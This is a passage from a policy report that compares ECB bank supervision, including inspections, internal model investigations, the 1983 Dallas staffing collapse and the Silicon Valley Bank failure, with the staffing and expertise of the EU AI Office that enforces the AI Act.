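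On-site inspections took an average of 33 weeks from the kick-off meeting to the final report in 2025 and 29 weeks in 2026, according to *More risk-focused and effective on-site investigations* (Mercier, Ripoll Sánchez and Kostribova, 2026). Inspectors typically spend between 4 and 16 of those weeks on site. A bank whose inspection started in January 2025 might therefore have received the final report in late August, with the follow-up still to come.

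The ECB launched 163 inspections of significant banks in 2025:

| Area | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 44 | 40 |
| Internal governance | 24 | 31 |
| IT risk | 19 | 22 |
| Business model and profitability | 22 | 15 |
| Capital | 13 | 15 |
| Market risk | 9 | 13 |
| Liquidity risk | 14 | 10 |
| Interest rate and credit spread risk | 18 | 9 |
| Operational resilience | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 165 | 163 |

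That is about 1.4 inspections per significant bank. The hypothetical bank would probably have more than one, while a small, stable bank might have none that year. Each inspection covers a single area, so most of a bank's business is not inspected in any given year, and supervisors rely on reported data for that part.

### Internal model investigations

Internal model investigations are the closest thing in banking supervision to testing an AI model. Banks need the ECB's permission to use their own capital models. For a loan portfolio, a model estimates how likely each borrower is to default and how much the bank would lose if they did. These estimates determine the portfolio's risk weight, the percentage of the loans that counts towards the bank's risk exposure.

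If the hypothetical bank has €10 billion of loans with a risk weight of 50%, they add €5 billion to its risk exposure. At the average requirement of 15.6%, the bank needs €780 million of capital for them. A new model that lowers the risk weight to 40% would reduce this by €156 million, to €624 million. The bank therefore has a strong interest in a model that makes its loans look safe, much as an AI provider has an interest in tests that make its AI model look safe.

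The ECB launched 77 investigations in 2025, 66 of them into credit risk. Elsewhere it says it conducted 74. Banks triggered more than 90% of the investigations by asking for approval to use a new model, materially change an existing one or extend one to other loans. The ECB started about 5% on its own initiative. Many banks submit a standard set of documents before they formally apply, and the ECB tells them whether they seem ready.

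The investigators check whether the model's method makes economic sense and meets the legal requirements. They also check how the bank controls the model's use, including the data that go into it, the IT systems that run it, the way staff assign ratings to borrowers, and the work of the bank's own validation unit. They can also ask the bank to test how the model performs under past or imagined market conditions.

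The ECB reports an average of 16 findings per investigation in 2025, almost half of which were of high severity. The findings most often concerned the description of the model, the processes around it and its validation. In models that estimate the probability of default, about two-fifths of the findings were severe, and close to two-thirds of those concerned how risk was measured or how the ratings were structured.

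In one group of cases, banks wanted to extend their models to equity prime brokerage, which includes lending to hedge funds. They used a calculation engine designed for a different kind of risk and did not properly model sudden jumps in what clients might owe them.

The high number of severe findings is striking because most of these banks had asked for the investigation and had time to prepare. Their own validation units had normally examined the models first. Some of the investigations dealt with faults the ECB had already found, so the average may not represent all bank models. But the findings suggest that a company's internal checks can miss a lot even when the company knows a supervisor will look at the same model.

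An investigation usually ends in a binding decision. The ECB can refuse permission to use the model, or make the bank fix a fault first. It can also exclude certain loans, increase the capital figure the model produces, or let the bank use the model while it fixes faults by a deadline. If the bank misses the deadline, it may lose the permission.

### Where the likeness to AI testing ends

The biggest difference is that a bank needs the ECB's permission to get the savings from a new model, which gives it every reason to cooperate. AI providers need no licence, so the AI Office would usually have to start an evaluation itself. Bank supervisors started only about one in twenty investigations themselves.

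Bank models are also easier to judge than frontier AI models. A credit risk model makes narrow predictions, which the supervisor can compare over the years with how many borrowers actually defaulted. An AI evaluator may be looking for an ability, such as helping with a cyberattack, that the model has never shown in public. If a test does not find that ability, the test may have been too weak.

The ECB also has a safe fallback if it does not trust a bank's risk model. The bank can use the standard risk weights in EU law or hold extra capital. A general-purpose AI model has no standard version that a provider could use instead, so the AI Office would have to ask for specific safeguards or restrict the model.

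However, the AI Act may allow deeper access than bank supervision does. Evaluators with access as deep as an employee's might be able to design and run their own experiments, whereas the ECB's investigators have read-only access and normally depend on the bank to run the model.

Threat-led penetration testing, a newer form of bank supervision, comes closer to adversarial testing of AI. The ECB began these tests of significant banks in 2025, as a new task under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. Specialists attack a bank's systems using the methods of real attackers, to see whether they can get in and whether the bank notices. The ECB has set up a team to oversee the tests but does not need to employ all the attackers itself. The AI Office could similarly use outside experts for its evaluations, though it would still need staff who can judge the results.

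### Getting faults fixed

Inspections and internal model investigations led to almost 63% of the new supervisory measures in 2025. Each measure is a recommendation or binding requirement to fix a particular fault. Credit risk accounted for 42.5% of the measures and internal governance for 10.7%. If the ECB had relied only on reports and meetings, it would presumably have missed many of these faults or found them later.

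The bank's Joint Supervisory Team follows each measure until the bank has dealt with it. After a binding decision, the bank must send an action plan, and the team may ask for progress reports before the final deadline. Banks can submit evidence and track their open measures through an online portal. If the bank's fix is inadequate, the team can ask for more information and changes to the plan, or the ECB can take stronger measures.

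Supervision of climate risks shows how this escalation works. The ECB expected banks to improve how they manage these risks by the end of 2024, and gave them several rounds of feedback. In 2023 and 2024 it issued 37 binding decisions to banks with serious deficiencies, and 31 of these decisions included a penalty for every day of delay. The vast majority of banks complied before the deadline. In 2025 the ECB imposed a total penalty of €187,650 on one that had not. That is a small amount for a large bank, so the formal decision and the publicity probably mattered more than the money.

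Other faults have lasted much longer. Many banks still struggle to collect and combine data about their own risks, which is a particular problem when supervisors rely on the same data. In 2025, after three years of increased attention, the ECB reported only gradual progress. It now sets deadlines and intermediate steps, and can impose binding measures and daily penalties on banks that fall behind.

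The ECB also punishes some failures to follow its decisions. Four of the five fines it imposed directly on banks in 2025 were for breaching its decisions on internal credit risk models. The ECB passes the test of following up until faults are fixed, in the sense that it has staff to track them and powers to escalate, but this does not guarantee that banks fix them quickly.

### Simpler procedures since 2024

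The ECB is now trying to make this work less uniform. After outside experts critically assessed its supervisory review in 2023, it began reforming the review in 2024, and in 2025 it started a wider project covering inspections, models, data and decisions. The ECB's *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience* (2025) presents the changes as a way to use "finite resources" for the most important risks.

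Supervisors can now spread some assessments over several years and spend less time on risks they consider tolerable, instead of assessing every risk at every bank with the same intensity each year. In 2025 the ECB used this multi-year approach for 75% of the elements of the review. The hypothetical bank still gets a decision on its capital, but parts of that decision may rest on work from an earlier year. The cycle is still regular but slower for stable banks, and a problem in a low-priority area could go unnoticed for longer.

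The ECB also wants fewer supervisory measures. Since July 2025 it has treated findings differently according to their severity, so a bank can report online that it has fixed a minor fault and the team can close the finding more quickly. The number of new measures fell in 2025, but the total is a poor measure of success because the fall could mean that banks had fewer faults, that supervisors dealt with more of them informally, or both. The ECB developed a framework in 2025 for evaluating its effectiveness, but it acknowledges that results can take years to appear and may have other causes.

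Inspections are becoming shorter and more targeted. Mercier and colleagues report that the average inspection report is 20% shorter than in 2025, and that the ECB reserves its most intensive investigations for complex or serious risks. Members of the Joint Supervisory Teams now join inspections more often. This should speed up follow-up, but it could also make the inspectors' view a little less independent.

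Guidance for banks is also shrinking. After a review of about 130 supervisory publications, the ECB decided to discontinue around 40 (Huertas, Weiss and Schmidt, 2026, *Fewer publications, clearer legal status and a more judgement-led model*).

The biggest change is to internal models. Under the old rules, banks needed approval before they could use a materially changed model, and they often had to run the old and new versions side by side for long periods (Koranyi, *ECB to speed up approval of banks' capital risk model changes*). Since 1 October 2026, they have been able to use most changed credit risk models shortly after submitting a complete application. The bank's internal control function must credibly confirm that the model complies with the rules, but the ECB no longer investigates every material change on site (ECB, 2026).

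To limit the risk, the ECB does not let a bank's risk weights fall below 98% of their current level until investigators have checked the changed model. The hypothetical bank in the earlier example could lower its risk weight from 50% to 49% but not to 40%, so it would save €15.6 million of capital instead of €156 million. A bank that extends a model to new loans gets no reduction before an investigation. In sensitive cases, the ECB can still insist on checking the model first.

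Banks thus rely more on their own checks at first, which looks risky given how many severe faults investigators found in 2025. But bank requests have taken up nearly all of the investigators' time. The ECB wants to use the time it saves to choose more models itself, for example those that produce unusual results compared with other banks' models. Its investigations would then focus more on where supervisors expect problems.

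## What happened when bank supervisors lost staff or acted late

Supervisors spend the most time on large and troubled banks, so a simple comparison between banks could make supervision look harmful. To learn whether staff numbers matter, researchers need cases where supervision changed for reasons unrelated to the banks. Two American studies come close to meeting this condition, and both suggest that banks take fewer risks when supervisors give them more attention. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 is harder to interpret, because the bank's supervisors were short of staff but also saw many of its problems and acted slowly.

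### An office move that emptied a supervisor

Savings and loan associations are US lenders that take deposits and traditionally make home loans. In 1980 they held about a quarter of all assets at US deposit-taking institutions. Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks employed supervisors who visited the associations in their districts, judged their loans and managers, and asked them to correct problems. A federal board in Washington employed separate examiners, who checked the books.

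In September 1983 the regional bank for the ninth district (Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas) moved from Little Rock to Dallas. The official reason was better transport links. Texas had wanted the move since the 1950s, and Arkansas could no longer block it after its most influential senator died. The condition of the local associations seems to have played no part. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) therefore uses the move as a natural experiment.

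The move came only months after its approval, and the relocation packages were meagre. Of the 48 employees in the supervision division, 37 resigned, including the chief. According to the 2018 draft by Kandrac and Schlusche, almost all of the eleven who stayed were clerical staff or junior assistants. Only two worked in the field. They divided the district's almost 500 associations along the Red River, about 250 each. In the later years of the savings and loan crisis, a supervisor normally had no more than three.

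Fewer of the examiners left, but the move disrupted their work too. Examinations per association fell by 28% in the following year, and most of those carried out lasted part of a day instead of several days. In fiscal year 1984, 43% of the district's examiners were trainees, compared with 22% nationally. A government order to reduce staff at the end of 1983 made recruitment harder.

The shortage lasted about two years. Many associations had not had a full examination for two or three years. In early 1986 the other eleven districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for an intensive six-week campaign. Examinations rose to more than three times the 1985 level, and enforcement actions increased by 76%. Staff also sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice.

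### What the associations did in the meantime

Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered associations in the ninth district with those operating under the same federal rules in the rest of the country. They measured risk as the share of assets in commercial property loans, construction loans and certain subsidiaries. Congress had only recently let associations expand into these areas, and few managers had experience with them.

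The estimate is the change in the ninth district after the move minus the change elsewhere over the same period. This removes any fixed difference between the districts and any trend that affected the whole country. The ninth district and the rest of the country had followed parallel trends in the year before the move.

Afterwards, the share of risky investments rose by 3.3 to 5.0 percentage points more in the ninth district than elsewhere, depending on how many other factors the calculation accounted for. The share had been 9.8% at the end of 1982, so the additional rise was between a third and a half of that level. By the end of 1985 the gap had grown to more than seven points.

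That was a lot for an industry with very little capital. By the mid-1980s, the average association's tangible capital was less than 1% of its assets. At that ratio, an association with $100 million in assets would have had less than $1 million to absorb losses. If it had put an extra $7 million into risky property, a 15% loss on that money would have wiped it out.

The associations in the ninth district also grew about 15% to 21% faster than the others. Their reported capital ratios rose by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, but only because accounting rules let them count items such as goodwill and deferred losses as capital. Without these items, their ratios fell by about one percentage point relative to other associations.

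This is probably the most important result for document review, because a supervisor who read only the headline capital ratio would have concluded that these associations were becoming safer. The same problem could arise in any field where companies report on themselves, including AI. Kandrac and Schlusche could separate the weak capital from the rest because the filings contained the details. The supervisor had two people in the field, so it had little chance of doing this for hundreds of associations at the time.

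Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the extra risks raised the odds of failure by 30%, or the probability by about five percentage points. The failure rate elsewhere was 26%. That would mean about 24 additional failures, which cost the federal deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. The cost of a failure, as a share of the failed association's assets, was also 30 to 48 percentage points higher in the district. One reason was delay. The odds that a failed association had already been below the minimum capital requirement a year before it failed were two to three times as high as elsewhere.

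### How far to trust the 1983 result

Texas is the obvious worry, because it had an oil and property boom in the early 1980s. Kandrac and Schlusche tested this in several ways:

- Excluding Texas hardly changed the result.
- Associations in Arkansas, which had little oil, took on more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, which belonged to another district.
- Comparing the ninth district only with the neighbouring Atlanta district, or with closely matched associations elsewhere, gave similar estimates.
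- Commercial banks of similar size and business in the ninth district, which had different supervisors, showed no statistically significant increase in risk.

These checks make it unlikely that the regional economy explains the whole effect. However, the estimates may be less precise than they look, because only one district lost its supervisors and the statistical method treats that district's counties as largely separate pieces of evidence.

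The risk-taking stopped growing when the extra staff arrived in 1986, and Kandrac and Schlusche see this as further support. But oil prices collapsed at about the same time, which would have discouraged property lending anyway, so the rise in risk-taking after the move is better evidence than the halt.

Kandrac and Schlusche estimated the 24 extra failures indirectly. They measured the effect of risky investments on failures in other districts and applied the result to the ninth district. They call this calculation naive.

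The study also can't isolate the effect of staff numbers, because the district lost experienced people, their knowledge of local firms, its head of supervision and many examinations all at once. Losing 77% of a division within months is also very different from running one that is 10% or 20% too small. The study is strong evidence that banks behave differently when supervision nearly stops, but it doesn't show how many supervisors are enough.

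### More hours for otherwise similar banks

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) is more useful on that point because it compares banks that all had working supervisors. It relies on how the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, divides supervision among twelve regional Reserve Banks, each of which supervises the banking groups in its district. The district boundaries go back to 1913, and some districts now have many huge banks while others have none.

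At the end of 2014, the third-largest bank in the St Louis district had $15 billion in assets, while the fifth largest in the New York district had $516 billion. If managers at each Reserve Bank concentrate on their own largest banks, a $15 billion bank would get more attention in St Louis than in New York.

Hirtle and colleagues studied supervisors' time records from 2006 to 2014. In their working paper, revised in 2019, they found that the top banks in each district (the five largest, plus any others close in size to the fifth) received more than twice as many hours of supervision as their size, complexity, performance and supervisory ratings would predict.

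They then matched each top bank with two similar banks that were not among the largest in their own districts, and compared the results from 1991 to 2014. The top banks had about 25% fewer bad loans as a share of lending, and their earnings were about 40% less volatile. The gap in bad loans widened when the industry was in trouble. The top banks' profitability and growth were not significantly lower.

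Hirtle and colleagues estimate that 20% more supervisory hours go with 9% to 10% less volatile earnings. They convert this into capital with a measure of how far a bank is from default:

distance to default = (capital ratio + return on assets) ÷ volatility of the return

A hypothetical bank with a capital ratio of 10%, a return of 1% and volatility of 0.5 percentage points has a distance to default of (10 + 1) ÷ 0.5 = 22. If volatility falls by a tenth to 0.45, the distance rises to 24.4. With volatility unchanged, the bank would need a capital ratio of about 11.2% to reach the same distance. Using figures from their own sample, Hirtle and colleagues estimate that 20% more supervisory hours has the same benefit as adding 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points of capital. They warn that this doesn't mean a supervisor can simply add hours and accept less capital.

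The result has several limits:

- A bank's rank in its district is not random. The largest bank in a region may have better managers or more loyal customers, although adding recent performance and market value to the matching did not change the main findings.
- When Hirtle and colleagues also controlled for conditions in each district, the difference in the average level of bad loans was no longer statistically significant. The results on earnings volatility held up.
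- The very largest banks drop out because they have no match. The biggest top bank in the comparison had just under $100 billion in assets, far less than the average significant bank in the euro area.
- Time records show how long supervisors worked, but not how well.
- Failures were too rare to study, so the evidence concerns risk and not collapse.

It is also unclear what the supervisors did with the extra hours. Top banks did not receive significantly more formal findings and were not significantly more likely to have a risk committee or a chief risk officer. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that frequent contact may strengthen a bank's own risk managers in internal arguments. If so, counting findings or decisions would miss much of what supervisors achieve.

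*Bank Supervision*, a 2020 literature review by Hirtle and Kovner, concludes that more intensive supervision reduces risk-taking but finds less agreement on its costs. On staffing, however, Kandrac and Schlusche cite a 2014 study by Agarwal and others that found no link between the number of examiners and how lenient they were. In both the 1983 and supervisory-hours studies, the main authors all worked for the Federal Reserve, which has an interest in showing that supervision works, though both papers appeared in leading academic journals.

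### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank grew very quickly on deposits from technology companies and their investors. It invested much of the money in bonds that lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. It failed on 10 March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review that April, led by Michael Barr, then its Vice Chair for Supervision. It put the bank's board and managers first among the causes, but also criticised the bank's supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco.

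The bank had belonged to a category for regional banks with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets, which supervisors followed less intensively. In February 2021 it crossed into the category for large banks. The Federal Reserve found that no defined plan existed for the change, so the new team took shape only after the bank had crossed the threshold. The main steps were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
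| March 2021 | San Francisco asks for 12 more staff, for a total of 20 full-time equivalents |
| June 2021 | Washington approves the request |
| July 2021 | The regional team completes a last "satisfactory" rating, and the large-bank team is due to take over |
| November 2021 | Supervisors issue six findings on liquidity, having discussed a downgrade for poor governance |
| May 2022 | They find serious weaknesses in the board, risk management and internal audit |
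| August 2022 | They formally downgrade the bank |
| December 2022 | The team has 15 full-time staff and warns senior officials about the bank's liquidity |
| March 2023 | The bank fails while an agreement requiring it to fix its faults is still in draft |

Supervisors had issued 54 findings since 2019, and 31 were still open when the bank failed. Some faults take years to fix, so an open finding does not necessarily mean neglect. But six of the 31 dealt with liquidity and had been open for 16 months.

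### Were there too few supervisors?

The Federal Reserve's figures support this explanation for the years before 2021. Supervisors spent fewer hours on the bank between 2017 and 2019, even as it grew rapidly. Hours fell again in 2020, when the Federal Reserve paused examinations because of the pandemic. The bank received fewer supervisory resources than comparable banks until the end of 2021.

The wider system had a similar problem. From 2016 to 2022, US banks' assets rose by 37%, while the Federal Reserve's supervisory headcount fell by 3%. Assets per supervisor rose by about 41%, partly because of inflation.

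Examiners' skills mattered as well as their numbers. Those assigned to the regional category usually came from a pool that also covered community banks, and the Federal Reserve concluded that they may have lacked experience with the governance of larger, more complex banks. Examiners rated the bank's liquidity "strong" every year from 2017 to 2021.

A staff shortage explains much less of what happened from late 2021. Supervision hours rose sharply after the bank changed category. The team was five people short of its approved size, but its 15 full-time supervisors were not a small team for one bank. The ECB probably averages no more than 15 of its own staff per significant bank.

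The team also found important faults. In a December 2022 memo, it reported that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, 12.5% of their balances, and that the bank might have to sell bonds at a loss if withdrawals continued. With five more people, the team might have produced this warning sooner, but senior officials in San Francisco and Washington had it more than three months before the bank failed.

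Signature Bank in New York, which also failed in March 2023, is a clearer case of understaffing. Its main federal supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), said it could not adequately staff a dedicated team because of persistent shortages in its New York office. According to JD Supra's *FRB, FDIC and GAO release reports*, the FDIC did some planned reviews late or not at all, and it issued an interim downgrade only the day before the bank failed. The missed reviews support the FDIC's explanation, although an agency has an interest in blaming its budget for its own mistakes.

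### Were they unwilling to act?

In late 2021 the new supervisory team considered rating Silicon Valley Bank's governance as deficient. The team and officials in San Francisco and Washington decided they did not yet have enough evidence, partly because the previous team had just called the bank satisfactory. The downgrade came about nine months later. Supervisors then began work on an agreement to fix the faults. The agreement had to go through several offices and a California state agency, and supervisors also waited to see whether findings from further examinations should be added to it.

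Staff told the reviewers that expectations had changed under the previous Vice Chair for Supervision, Randal Quarles, with pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before criticising them. In 2021, staff told the bank to expect a formal agreement about its IT weaknesses, then dropped the plan because they believed policymakers would not pursue it.

This is fairly strong evidence that supervisors were reluctant to act, but weaker evidence of why. There was no written policy of holding back, and the account of a changed culture comes mostly from interviews conducted after an embarrassing failure. The review was also quick, and the Federal Reserve was investigating itself.

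The *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (September 2023), by the Federal Reserve's independent Inspector General, lists three main faults: supervision did not keep up with the bank's growth, the bank's move to a new supervisory category went badly, and examiners should have looked more closely at rising interest rates. The law firm Davis Polk (2023) noted that a less assertive supervisory culture is not among them. It argued that, if the Inspector General is right, weakening banks' procedural protections because of Barr's review would be a mistake.

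Another explanation, from a witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023), is that examiners already had considerable tools but focused on the wrong things, almost like management consultants. The list of open findings partly supports this. Judging by their titles, about 15 of the 31 findings concerned IT, data or outside suppliers. Only one was specifically about interest-rate risk, and supervisors opened it in November 2022. But the six findings on liquidity and the three on the board, risk management and audit did concern the bank's central problems.

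Supervisors had too few hours and too little expertise, which probably helps explain why they kept rating a fast-growing bank satisfactory until 2021. Reluctance and slow procedures probably better explain why a larger team then took so long to act. The generous old ratings added to the delay because they became a reason not to downgrade the bank. Examiners can grow too close to a bank, but that is a less likely cause of this delay because the large-bank team was new.

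Research on other banks also suggests that supervisors' willingness to act matters independently of staff numbers. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) shows that US supervisors foresee most failures quite accurately. During the 2008 financial crisis, stricter supervision led banks to recognise more losses and pay smaller dividends, and failing banks closed sooner. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) found that banks with unexpectedly lenient examiners tended to take more risks later. The EU's auditors likewise found the ECB too lenient with the weakest banks.

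### The Federal Reserve's staff cuts

In late October 2025 Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor as Vice Chair for Supervision, told staff that she planned to cut the Federal Reserve's supervision and regulation division by about 30%. According to Banking Dive, the division would shrink from 500 employees to about 350 by the end of 2026, as far as possible through retirements, normal departures and voluntary redundancy. The Federal Reserve was already planning to cut its total workforce by about 10%, a plan that Reuters' *Fed's Bowman plans to cut bank supervision unit by about 30%* links to President Trump's efforts to shrink the federal government.

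Bowman defends the reorganisation by arguing that supervision should be more efficient and concentrate on the main financial risks. In March 2026 she called Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse "a failure of supervision and a failure of bank management" (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*). If the main problem was that supervisors focused on the wrong things, a smaller division with better priorities could in principle do a better job.

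Barr publicly criticized the cuts in November 2025, arguing that they would make it harder for supervisors to act quickly and forcefully, and that the Federal Reserve had needed nearly a decade to build up its capacity (AFP's *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025)). Former regulators warned that the cuts could make the division less efficient (Central Banking's *Bowman's Fed may limp on by after staff cuts*). Senators who opposed the plan wrote to Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell. In 2026, senators asked Bowman about reports that she may have pressured or removed examiners after bank executives complained (Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership*).

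The 30% cut affects the division in Washington. The regional Reserve Banks employ the teams that supervise banks from day to day, so the cut does not mean 30% fewer examiners. Washington staff oversee those teams, take part in rating decisions and help draft formal agreements with banks. Having fewer staff could delay approval of these agreements, but approval could also become faster if Bowman removes some of the steps that delayed Silicon Valley Bank's agreement.

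Neither study can show which is more likely. The 1983 district lost over three-quarters of its supervision staff unexpectedly, while the Federal Reserve has had more than a year to plan. Hirtle and colleagues counted only the hours of Reserve Bank staff, not those of the Washington division. The 1983 case does suggest that voluntary departures are risky because managers can't fully control who leaves. The Dallas office was left with mostly clerical and junior staff and had to train new people.

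Bowman has also ordered a new outside review of the 2023 failures. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* page describes the first review as rushed and limited in scope. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators questioned the independence of the contractor, Starling Trust Sciences, because it appeared to have close ties to Quarles. By September, Bowman said early results supported her call for new reporting practices among supervisors (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*).

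The reorganisation of the Washington division was complete by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks* (2026). In October Bowman announced a further change, which groups bank supervision into five regions under a single regional leader. The Washington division has until the end of December 2026 to shrink to about 350 people. The Federal Reserve also plans to raise the size thresholds at which stricter standards apply, Berry reported in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (2026). It made a similar change in 2018, when it raised the threshold for large-bank supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years.

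## The AI Office: staff, skills and hiring

The AI Office had more than 140 employees in mid-2026, but only about half worked in the two units that enforce the AI Act. About 40 of these were in the AI Safety unit, which evaluates the most capable models. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two units in 2027.

### What the headcounts count

The published figures cover different groups of people:

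| Date | Staff | Whom the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 140 | Planned size of the whole Office |
| December 2024 | about 85 | Whole Office, including about 30 working on the AI Act |
| Autumn 2025 | more than 125 | Whole Office |
| June 2026 | more than 140 | Whole Office, including more than 40 in the AI Safety unit |
| July 2026 | 36 | AI Safety unit |
| July 2026 | 71 | AI Safety unit and Regulation and Compliance unit |
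| September 2026 | about 40 | AI Safety unit |

*EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (Law Society Gazette, 2024) reported that the Office would have more than 140 staff when it began work on 16 June 2024, but this first figure was a target. The Office was a reorganised Commission unit and, according to Euronews (2024), still had to recruit some 80 of the 140, so it probably opened with about 60 people.

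The figure of 85 comes from Axel Voss, a German MEP who helped negotiate the AI Act. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024) complained that only about 30 of the 85 were implementing the Act. The Commission had promised 80 additional staff for this work in December 2023, but Voss thought it was spreading them across the whole Office, including teams for international coordination and "AI for societal good". The article appeared on the news site Euractiv on 18 December 2024, so its numbers are now two years old.

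In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the whole Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of that year, which would have brought the total to about 160. In June 2026, however, Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, gave the total only as "more than 140" in a parliamentary reply (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Either the Office hired fewer people than planned or departures offset some of the hiring. The Office took about two years to reach the size announced at the start.

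The European Commission's *European AI Office* page still lists more than 125 staff, although it also mentions a political agreement from May 2026, so that number is probably out of date. The page lists six units. Judging by their names, four of them deal with research, innovation and uses of AI, for example in robotics and health, and have little to do with supervising companies.

The most useful figure is therefore the 71 people in the other two units, from a Commission briefing in late July 2026 (Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*). The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) put the AI Safety unit at 36 people that same week. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), the New York Times reported about 40 in September. The difference may come from departures or from whether a count includes people on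 temporary contracts.

If the AI Safety unit has 36 to 40 people, the Regulation and Compliance unit has 31 to 35. The compliance unit's staff also work on the rules for AI products, so between 36 and 71 people supervise AI models.

Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the Office was expanding by 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. These are probably the posts, about 40 in number, that Politis says will become available during 2027, so it is too early to add them to the 71.

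Even so, the number of enforcement staff has more than doubled since December 2024, if the 30 people Voss counted belonged to the same two units. If the Commission fills all the new posts and nobody leaves, the units will have about 110 people by the end of 2027. Voss wanted them to have more than 200 by the end of 2025.

### Other work for the same people

Transformer puts the Office's responsibilities under the Act at well over 100. Much of this work has nothing to do with checking a particular company's model. The Office also has to:

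- help national authorities apply the Act consistently, and support the AI Board and the Advisory Forum, a body that represents companies, researchers and civil society;
- write guidelines, codes of practice and templates;
- handle complaints from the public, reports from whistleblowers at AI companies, and concerns from businesses that build on other companies' models;
- cooperate with governments and AI institutes outside the EU.

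Some of these tasks recur. In November 2026 alone, the Advisory Forum and the AI Board met in Brussels, and the Commission asked for feedback on the Office's draft template for assessing how high-risk AI systems affect fundamental rights, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Voss cited late guidance as a sign of the staff shortage in 2024. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models missed its deadline of 2 May 2025 too (Euronews, 2025). That delay is weaker evidence of a shortage, because the Code also depended on long negotiations with companies and other groups.

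The AI Omnibus then extended the AI Office's duties to supervising AI systems that companies build on their own models or that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. ChatGPT appears to qualify on both grounds, because OpenAI develops the chatbot and the model, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. National authorities normally supervise chatbots that other companies build on OpenAI's model.

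Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people that they are talking to a machine, and companies have had to label deepfakes. Providers of older systems had until 2 December to comply with the labelling rules. A ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent also took effect that day. Popular chatbots will probably generate many complaints, and the Office has to decide which to pursue.

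The Omnibus also removed some work for now by postponing the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The Office still has to prepare guidance before the rules apply.

In November 2025 the AI Office planned to hire another 53 staff for two new tasks, centralised enforcement and a regulatory sandbox where companies can test AI under supervision (Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*). It is unclear whether the roughly 40 posts expected in 2027 are part of those 53. If they are, much of the growth may go into supervising chatbots and other products, and the team that evaluates models may grow much less than the total suggests. Similarly, the ECB received posts for new laws but still lacked inspectors for existing work.

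### Skills and leadership

According to Virkkunen's reply, most of the AI Safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Office recruited 27 "technology specialists" in two rounds in 2024. Voss noted that it published its first call for legal and policy staff only in December of that year.

Some of them came from well-known institutions. Transformer names three:

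- Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, who was the unit's first staff member;
- Simon Möller, who came from Google;
- Friederike Grosse-Holz, who came from Britain's AI Security Institute.

Hires like these matter because a supervisor has to judge whether a company's tests were good enough to find a dangerous ability, which is hard for someone who has never run such tests.

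But the unit has to cover several systemic risks. The Next Web lists four from the Commission's guidance: biological attacks, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. If the unit divided 36 people equally among them, each risk would have nine, including managers and administrative staff. A team strong in cybersecurity could still have few people who can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen.

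The two main technical leadership posts stayed empty for a long time. When the Office opened in June 2024, it had no head of AI Safety and no lead scientific adviser, and appointments were not expected before the summer, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024).

The safety unit waited 18 months for a head. Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy, was appointed in December 2025 (Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). By then the Code of Practice was finished and the duties for new models had applied for four months.

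The adviser's post took even longer to fill. The job advertisement asked for someone to lead the Office's scientific approach to general-purpose AI, with a particular focus on testing models alongside the safety unit. Applications closed in December 2024. By late July 2026, just before the enforcement powers took effect, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford. According to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*, the role covers the scientific assessment of general-purpose models and work on innovation, testing and model evaluation.

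In the Office's first months, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, warned against giving the adviser's job to an existing EU official. Petropoulos and Reddel argued in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that good scientists would be more willing to join if a respected scientist was already there. Abate's appointment fits that advice, but it came too late to help with the first two years of recruitment. Delescluse's background fits it less well, though a career in policy is useful for running a unit that has to turn test results into legal decisions, as long as others provide the technical judgement.

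### What the scientific panel can supply

The Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The European Commission (2025) set this number when it invited applications in June 2025. The Commission appointed the members a year later, two months before enforcement began (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

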